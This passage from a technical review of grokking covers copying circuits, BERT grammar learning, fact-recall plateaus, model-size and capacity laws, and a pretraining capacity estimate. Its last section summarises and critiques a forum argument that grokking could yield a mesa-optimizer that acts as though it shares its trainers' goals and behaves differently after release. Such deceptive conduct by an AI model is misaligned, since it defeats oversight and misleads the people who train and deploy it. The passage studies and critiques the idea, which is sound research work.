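Lv and colleagues then varied the number of passages per step. Models with small, medium and large batches all learned to copy after about 38,000 steps, although the largest batch used four times as many tokens as the smallest. But the loss depended on the number of tokens. Two models with similar losses can therefore differ greatly in copying ability, so a developer cannot judge that ability from the loss alone. Lv and colleagues compare the similar step counts with Wang and colleagues' finding that the size of the dataset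 does not affect the speed of grokking. The comparison does not work, because the larger datasets took more steps.

They also found that induction heads formed in earlier layers before later ones, and that copying emerged earlier with a higher learning rate. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the attention during training, moved the jump from 15 to 10 billion tokens. A weight decay of 0.1 raised the final accuracy but did not make the jump noticeably earlier, although the waiting-time formula of Liu and colleagues predicts a shorter delay. This delay most resembles a familiarity lag, if random strings count as an unfamiliar version of the repetition found in ordinary text.

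### Syntactic attention in BERT

BERT is a masked language model. It predicts words that the experimenters have hidden, using the words on both sides. When Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained the standard version on books and Wikipedia, its loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. This drop had two parts:

- **Structure.** Some attention heads began to focus on words that are grammatically related to the current one, such as a verb's object. Chen and colleagues measured this by checking how often the best head for each kind of relation pointed to the right word.
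- **Grammar scores.** Accuracy on BLiMP began to rise sharply soon afterwards, while the loss was still falling.

The order suggests that the model needs syntactic attention to judge grammar, but a correlation over time cannot establish this. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the two across 25 fully trained BERT models that differed only in random seed. They therefore intervened during training by adding a term to the loss:

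total loss = loss on hidden words + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ penalizes syntactic attention, and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

| Training | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74 percent |
| Syntactic attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74 percent |
| Syntactic attention penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67 percent |
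| Syntactic attention penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75 percent |

With the penalty applied throughout training, grammar scores never rose sharply. This is much stronger evidence than the timing alone, and a more direct test than Muckatira and colleagues' observations of attention. However, the score of 67 percent is well above chance, so the model learned some grammar in another way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may have suppressed a related kind of structure as well as the attention they measured.

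BERT's grammar scores improve after an internal structure forms, and both changes happen while the loss is falling fastest. In structural grokking, by contrast, the network changes its rule after its training performance has saturated. BERT's late grammar belongs with the loss plateaus, because the model was not yet fitting its data well and improved once it developed a useful structure. Chen and colleagues found the same abrupt changes when they replaced accuracy with continuous measures, so the changes were not an artifact of scoring answers as right or wrong.

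The weight norm rose throughout training, and began rising faster when grammar scores started to improve. If weight decay were removing a memorized solution with large weights, the norm would be expected to fall at this point. Intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many independent quantities the representations vary along, fell for most of training but rose between the two onsets.

### The plateau before fact recall

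Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a transformer with 44 million weights on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For a given person, 20 of these could appear in training and the other five were kept for testing, so a model could not succeed by memorizing sentences. The training biographies were also regenerated each time, with newly chosen templates in a random order.

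They compared the loss on the attribute values with a no-knowledge baseline, the loss of a model that knows how common each value is but nothing about individuals. With 100 equally likely university subjects, for example, the baseline for that attribute is ln 100, or about 4.6. Training had three phases:

1. The model quickly learned which values are possible, and its loss reached the baseline.
2. The loss stayed at the baseline, and almost none of the model's answers about individuals were right.
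3. The model began to learn facts about individuals, and the loss fell again.

The plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. At the default settings of 64,000 people and 128 biographies per step, each person appears about once every 500 steps, or 32 times in a full run. Doubling the population halves how often each person appears, so the model seems to need a certain number of biographies per person before it can connect a name with that person's facts.

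Zucchet and colleagues argue that during the plateau, the model builds attention circuits that carry information from a person's name to the place where the model predicts the attribute. Until these circuits exist, the error on a wrong birthplace is spread over irrelevant words, and the weights that store facts receive little useful correction. To test this, they trained new models from scratch using attention patterns saved at different stages of an earlier model's training. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model learned the facts without a plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because attention had first focused on the words that identify the type of attribute and ignored the name.

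The model learned the general distribution first and facts about individuals later. This delay is a loss plateau, with no gap between training and test performance, because the model could not yet recall the facts even in familiar wordings. Testing it on unseen people would not make the delay grokking, since no rule can predict a stranger's birthplace. When the model learned facts about the people in its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in that data.

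The three phases were the same for weight decays from 0.01 to 1, so the distribution of the data is a more likely cause of the plateau than weight decay. Making some people appear more often than others shortened the plateau. Training on a smaller group first also helped. In a population of 128,000, a model trained first on a subset and then on everyone recalled 95 percent of the attributes. A model trained only on 83,000 people recalled 98 percent of their attributes, which would be 63 percent of the attributes in the whole population. The attention circuits that the model builds for the first group apparently also work for people added later. Zucchet and colleagues speculate that similar plateaus occur for individual skills in models trained on natural text, but they tested only biographies.

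## When a large model would memorize before it generalizes

The small language models in the previous section generalized late, but none of them had memorized its training text first, as a grokking network does. Whether a network memorizes first depends on how much information the examples contain, how much the network can store, and how long each kind of solution takes to learn. Song and Ye measured all three on modular division in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*

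### Memorization time and generalization time

They trained two-layer transformers on half of the division table for each of the ten primes from 97 to 139. They varied only the width of the networks, with ten random starting points for each size and prime, and measured two times:

- **Generalization time**, T_gen, is the number of epochs until accuracy on held-out division problems reaches 99 percent.
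- **Memorization time**, T_mem, is the number of epochs until training accuracy reaches 99 percent on an equally large set of random answers, which a network can only memorize.

The smallest networks could not learn even the training problems. Somewhat larger ones learned the rule faster than they could memorize, so they became accurate on training and held-out problems together. Still larger networks memorized faster than they learned the rule, so they fitted the training problems first and generalized later. Both memorization time and the time to learn the rule fell with size, but memorization time fell more steeply.

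The measured delays can be very short. With the prime 113, all ten networks of about 138,000 weights generalized late, but the shortest delay was two epochs, or 26 training steps. Song and Ye call a network size "consistently grokking" if every run has a delay of at least one epoch.

They also measured training accuracy with dropout on and held-out accuracy with it off. Dropout lowers measured accuracy, so a network can fit the data before its recorded training accuracy reaches the milestone. On random answers, memorization appeared two to fourteen times faster when measured with dropout off, and the difference was largest in narrow networks. In 89 runs, held-out accuracy passed 98 percent although recorded training accuracy never reached 99. Some networks in the middle regime may therefore have memorized before they generalized.

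### How much a network can store

Song and Ye estimated storage with a method from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?* The idea is to train a network on random data and count how many bits its predictions save compared with guessing:

bits stored = Σ [log₂ V + log₂ p(right answer)]

Here V is the number of possible answers, and the sum runs over the training examples. For the prime 113, V is 115, because the operation symbol and the equals sign also count as possible answers. A network that gives every answer equal probability stores 0 bits per example. One that gives the right answer a probability of one half stores 5.85 bits, and one that is certain of the right answer stores log₂ 115, or 6.85 bits.

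As the random dataset grows, the total rises until the network is full. The highest total that Song and Ye found rose by about 0.785 bits for each extra weight. The training half of the division table for 113 has 113 × 112 / 2 = 6,328 examples, so memorizing it takes

6,328 × 6.85 ≈ 43,300 bits, or 43,300 / 0.785 ≈ 55,000 weights

For several primes, including 113, the first networks to learn both the training and held-out problems were slightly smaller than this kind of estimate. They had found a solution more compact than a list of the answers. But the capacity measurements used networks with only about 5,600 to 20,700 weights, so 55,000 is already an extrapolation.

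A network does not necessarily grok just because it can memorize its whole training set. Networks well above the size needed for that still generalized without a measured delay, and training found the rule before it memorized the data.

Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6 bits per weight in GPT-style models, more than four times Song and Ye's estimate. They trained networks of up to about 20 million weights on random sequences of 64 tokens for a million steps. Part of the difference probably comes from Song and Ye's use of dropout and a weight decay of 1, both of which work against memorizing. A capacity figure therefore depends on the training method as well as the network, and the two estimates give a rough range.

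### Where the two times cross

The capacity fraction is the information needed to memorize a dataset divided by the information the network can store:

f = (number of examples × log₂ V) / (0.785 × P)

where P is the number of weights. Song and Ye found that memorization time depended almost entirely on f. Networks of different sizes took about the same number of epochs if their training sets filled the same share of their capacity. They fitted these two laws, where p is the prime:

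T_mem = 2.94 × e^(15.5 f)

T_gen = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

For the prime 113, the laws give:

| Weights | Capacity fraction | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 15,000 | 270 |
| 150,000 | 0.37 | 880 | 170 |
| 240,000 | 0.23 | 100 | 100 |
| 500,000 | 0.11 | 16 | 45 |

These values are rough. The memorization law was fitted to capacity fractions of 0.22 and above, and it excludes 966 of the 1,640 runs because they never finished memorizing. A second fit, covering fractions from 0.018 to 0.513, gives 41 epochs in the last row instead of 16.

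Across the ten primes, the model size at which the measured curves crossed predicted the size at which consistent delays began, with a rank correlation of 0.988. This prediction was better than those based on the prime alone or storage capacity alone. But delays typically began at a size about 32 percent below the crossing. The two sizes also depend on shared data, since the same held-out accuracy curve determines both the generalization time and the delay.

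The offset changed with the training settings. When Song and Ye varied weight decay from 0 to 3, they could locate both the crossing and the start of the delays in only 19 of 42 cases. At a decay of 0.01, delays typically began at about a fifth of the predicted size, compared with about 70 percent in the one usable case at a decay of 1. The crossing predicts well how the starting point shifts from prime to prime, but it has to be recalibrated when the training settings change.

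### Datasets too large to grok

The same laws imply that some tables are too large for consistent grokking at any network size. The information in the table grows slightly faster than the square of the prime, and a network must grow at the same rate to keep the same capacity fraction. The larger network learns the rule in fewer epochs, but its memorization time doesn't change because it depends only on the capacity fraction. For large enough primes, the network therefore always learns the rule before it memorizes the table.

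The limit follows from setting the two laws equal. After taking logarithms and writing P in terms of f, all the terms with f go on one side:

γf − b ln(γf) = R(p)

The exponents of the two laws are γ = 15.5 and b = 1.11, and R(p) contains all the terms that depend on the prime p. The left side is never smaller than b(1 − ln b), or about 0.99, while R(p) falls as the prime grows, so the two sides cannot be equal for primes above 167.89 (95 percent interval 149 to 193). At that threshold, a network of about 1.8 million weights would need about nine epochs to either memorize or generalize. Its capacity fraction would be 0.07, a third of the lowest value used to fit the memorization law.

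Larger primes partly confirmed the prediction. The range of sizes with consistent delays narrowed, and no size tried at 193, 197 or 199 had a delay in all ten runs. But there were five exceptions above the limit, three at 173 and one each at 181 and 191. The count also depends on requiring a delay in all ten runs, since one size at 197 had delays in eight. When Song and Ye measured the two times directly at six primes above the limit, the curves still crossed at all of them. The evidence suggests that grokking disappears gradually as the table grows, rather than abruptly at 168.

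The most convincing test kept the prime at 197 and shrank the training set. With half the table, no model size tried had consistent delays. Consistent delays began at about 760,000 weights with 40 percent of the table, 214,000 with 30 percent, and 107,000 with 25 percent. With less data, memorizing was quick again and the delay returned.

### Four kinds of training

There is also a lower limit on the data, the critical dataset size, below which memorizing needs smaller weights than the rule. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, combined the two limits. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and found that larger networks can memorize more examples but also need fewer examples to learn the rule. A network 64 units wide reached near-perfect held-out accuracy with 3,000 sums, and one 32 units wide needed 4,000.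 This gives four possible outcomes:

| Amount of training data | What the network does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| below the critical size, within capacity | memorizes and never generalizes | width 32, 2,600 sums |
| near the critical size | memorizes, then generalizes partly | width 32, 3,000 sums |
| above the critical size, within capacity | groks | width 64, 3,000 sums |
| above capacity | memorizes some sums, then learns part of the rule | width 8, 3,000 sums |

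In the last case, which they call progression, training and held-out accuracy rise together. The network cannot reach a low training loss by memorizing, but it can lower the loss further by learning the rule. In grokking, the training loss is already low, and the preference for small weights drives the switch from memorizing to the rule. Accordingly, weight norms fell when networks grokked and rose during progression.

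Huang and colleagues also mixed 3,000 real sums with at least as many subtraction problems that had random answers. Accuracy on held-out sums then stayed near zero until the networks were about 1,570 times larger than a network trained on sums alone had to be. So filling a network with arbitrary facts does not by itself push it towards general rules, and can take up the capacity a rule would need. The 1,570 figure is rough, since they reported the best of three runs and made the networks both deeper and wider. The mixture is still closer to pretraining than a pure arithmetic table, because a language model has to learn names and dates as well as rules.

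Morris and colleagues found a related pattern on web text. They trained separate models on datasets of increasing size, and the loss on new text began to improve only once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. They write that "grokking" begins at this point, but they are comparing finished models trained on different amounts of data, so their result doesn't involve a delay within a training run.

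### The same calculation for a pretrained model

The figures for this calculation are public for OLMoE, the model in which Li and colleagues reported local grokking. The model has 6.9 billion weights, of which about 1.3 billion are active for any one token (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024, *OLMoE*). At 3.6 bits each, all 6.9 billion weights could store about 25 billion bits, or 3.1 gigabytes. The training corpus has 4.06 trillion tokens and takes up 17,400 gigabytes as plain text.

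Comparing those two sizes directly would overstate the problem, because much of any text is predictable from general knowledge of the language. Memorizing a passage only requires storing the part that can't be predicted this way. OLMoE's training loss of about 1.7 is a rough measure of that part, equal to 1.7 / ln 2, or about 2.45 bits per token. At that rate, the corpus holds about 10 trillion bits to memorize.

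| | Division modulo 113 | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 138,000 | 6.9 billion |
| Assumed capacity per weight | 0.785 bits | 3.6 bits |
| Total capacity | 108,000 bits | 25 billion bits |
| Information to memorize | 43,300 bits | 10 trillion bits |
| Capacity fraction | 0.40 | 400 |

OLMoE is 50,000 times larger than the division network but has far less capacity relative to its data. It could store the equivalent of about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of one percent of its corpus. It would need about seven trillion weights to bring its capacity fraction down to 0.40. OLMoE is not unusual, since Morris and colleagues estimate that contemporary language models have 100 or more training tokens per weight. Even 100 would give a capacity fraction of about 70, with the same bits per token and per weight.

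This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data the laws were fitted to. Song and Ye measured memorization time mostly at capacity fractions below one, in networks thousands of times smaller than OLMoE, and their law has no meaningful value at 400. Morris and colleagues measured capacity on ordinary transformers, and a mixture-of-experts model may store less because each token reaches only a few experts. The lower figure of 0.785 bits per weight would raise the fraction to about 1,800. But the estimate would have to be too high by a factor of several hundred before OLMoE could store its whole corpus, so a model like it cannot memorize everything first and generalize afterwards.

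### Repeated passages and small datasets

The calculation treats the corpus as one dataset, but a model can memorize only part of it. Suppose a software license of 1,000 tokens appears in 10,000 documents. Storing it takes about 2,450 bits, the capacity of about 680 weights, and improves predictions on ten million tokens. Storing a 1,000-token page that appears once takes as much capacity but improves predictions on only 1,000 tokens. A model can therefore store repeated passages early, even though the corpus far exceeds its capacity.

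Even carefully deduplicated web text can contain enough duplicates to matter. Morris and colleagues found that 1 to 2 percent of their sequences from such a collection became duplicates when cut to 64 tokens. They removed these because careful deduplication was very important for measuring what models can reproduce. Muennighoff and colleagues removed documents that repeat a short phrase 32 or more times in a row, but this filter does not remove copies of the same passage in different documents.

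None of this shows that a model groks repeated passages. To do so, it would have to memorize a passage containing examples of a rule, such as a worksheet of arithmetic problems copied across many websites, and learn the rule long afterward. Other text that uses the rule might teach it sooner. Local grokking is most plausible for repeated passages like this, but Li and colleagues selected passages by their loss and did not count how often each appeared. Sorting the passages by number of copies and comparing the delays would test the idea.

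Fine-tuning is the other case where a large model could memorize before it generalizes. A set of 10,000 examples with 200 tokens each contains about five million bits by the same estimate, and a model with OLMoE's capacity could store it about 5,000 times over. If the timescale laws carry over at all, such a model should memorize the examples quickly. Whether it generalizes later then depends on the critical dataset size and how long training continues.

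### The conditions of the efficiency account in pretraining

The six conditions behind the efficiency account of Varma and colleagues fare as follows in pretraining:

1. **Two solutions.** This fails for the corpus as a whole, because no setting of the weights could store it. It can hold for repeated passages.
2. **A gap between them.** This probably fails for most of language. Rough rules help a model predict text long before it has the exact rule. A preference for common words, for example, gets many grammar items right. A gap is more likely for abilities that need several parts to work together, such as chaining two facts.
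3. **Enough data.** This holds for rules that text uses constantly, such as subject-verb agreement. For chained facts it is uncertain, because the number of different combinations matters more than the amount of text. The original condition also sets only a minimum. The results on division add a maximum, since a network with too much data to memorize quickly learns the rule first.
4. **Slow generalization.** For the whole corpus the comparison has no meaning, because memorizing it would never finish. For a repeated passage, the answer depends on how often the model reads the passage and how often it meets the same rule elsewhere.
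5. **Moderate pressure towards small weights.** Developers can use weight decay in pretraining, but it can reshape a solution by itself only when the training loss has almost stopped pushing on the weights. A language model's loss stays well above zero, and each new batch of text moves the weights. The rising norm during progression shows what can happen in that situation.
6. **Continued training.** OLMoE read 5.13 trillion tokens from a corpus of 4.06 trillion, which is about 1.3 passes, against some 110,000 in the original division run. Only passages with many copies get anything like repeated training after the model has fitted them.

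Conditions 1 and 6 most clearly fail, both because of the size of the corpus, and more weight decay would not fix either. A developer who wanted grokking would have to train a model many times on the same small set of examples, which is how the experiments on invented facts produced grokking.

### From grokking to learned optimizers

If training can replace a memorized solution with a general one, the general one might be a circuit that makes plans of its own. *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* (2022), a forum post by a writer who uses the name orthonormal, makes this argument. A mesa-optimizer is a part of a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, as distinct from the training process that shaped it. The argument goes as follows:

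1. A network learns to act in a complex, regular environment by trial and reward, and trains until it has memorized the best action in every situation.
2. A circuit that notices regularities and plans from them is much simpler than the full list of memorized actions.
3. Training favors simpler networks, so it hands the planning circuit the situations where the circuit's choice matches the memorized one.
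4. As the circuit improves, it takes over more situations.
5. Training has selected the circuit only for matching the memorized actions, so its aims in other situations are arbitrary.
6. If the circuit is much more capable than what it replaced, it may have capacity to spare. It might recognize how training selects it, act as though it shared the trainers' goal, and behave differently after release.

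Step 3 rests on an inequality. Handing over a set of situations makes the network simpler if

complexity of the memorized actions > complexity of the planning circuit + complexity of specifying the situations

Suppose that each memorized action adds 2 units of complexity, the planning circuit adds 300, and marking a situation as one for the planner adds 0.2. With 100 situations, memorizing has a total complexity of 200 and planning 320, so the model keeps the memorized actions. With 500 situations, the totals are 1,000 and 400, so the model uses the planner instead. The switch happens at about 167 situations. This is the same reasoning as in the critical dataset size, with complexity in place of weight norm.

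In a reply, another forum user doubted that grokking provides the mechanism, because the setups that produce it are "materially different" from language-model training. The commenter argued that simple solutions that generalize often exist but need many parts of a network to line up, and that weight decay, dropout and the training process itself favor these solutions once there is enough data. The commenter saw grokking as a sign of this more general pattern.

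The capacity calculation supports the objection for pretraining, because a model that can't store its corpus has no complete memorized solution for a planner to replace. The objection is weaker for later training on a small, fixed set of tasks, where a model may well memorize first. The post also allows for a planner that forms before the network overfits, as copying circuits do. But in that case the argument no longer depends on grokking, and its only support is the claim that planning is simpler than its alternatives.

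The post is partly wrong that larger models and more data both produce stronger and faster grokking. On modular division, larger networks did generalize in fewer epochs, and they were also the ones that memorized before generalizing. More data removed the delay. The post also counts the sudden formation of copying circuits in language models as grokking, but the loss on new text falls as these circuits form, which is closer to a loss plateau. The post bases its claim that a smooth loss curve hides many small grokking events on speculation by other researchers.

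Planning is plausibly simpler than a memorized list when there are many situations. But the planner also has to be simpler than every other general solution, and no grokking experiment has shown that it is. The rotation method for modular addition is a fixed calculation without search. Networks that answered two-hop questions after training with identity examples sometimes learned direct links instead of chaining the facts. A network that must act well in many situations could similarly learn rules of thumb.

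Two other parts of the argument have better support. Good behavior in training does not always determine behavior elsewhere. For example, networks trained on the same sentences learned opposite grammatical rules, though neither rule involved a goal. A planning circuit, if one formed, could also grow unnoticed while the loss curves stayed flat, as the rotation circuit did in modular addition.

Nothing in these experiments corresponds to the last step, in which the circuit works out how training selects it. The post supports this step by analogy with human evolution, in which people quickly became far more capable but did not make spreading their genes their goal. The analogy shows that a selection process can produce a planner with its own aims. It is weak evidence about whether training that replaces memorized answers would do so, because human ancestors did not start from a memorized list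 of correct actions.
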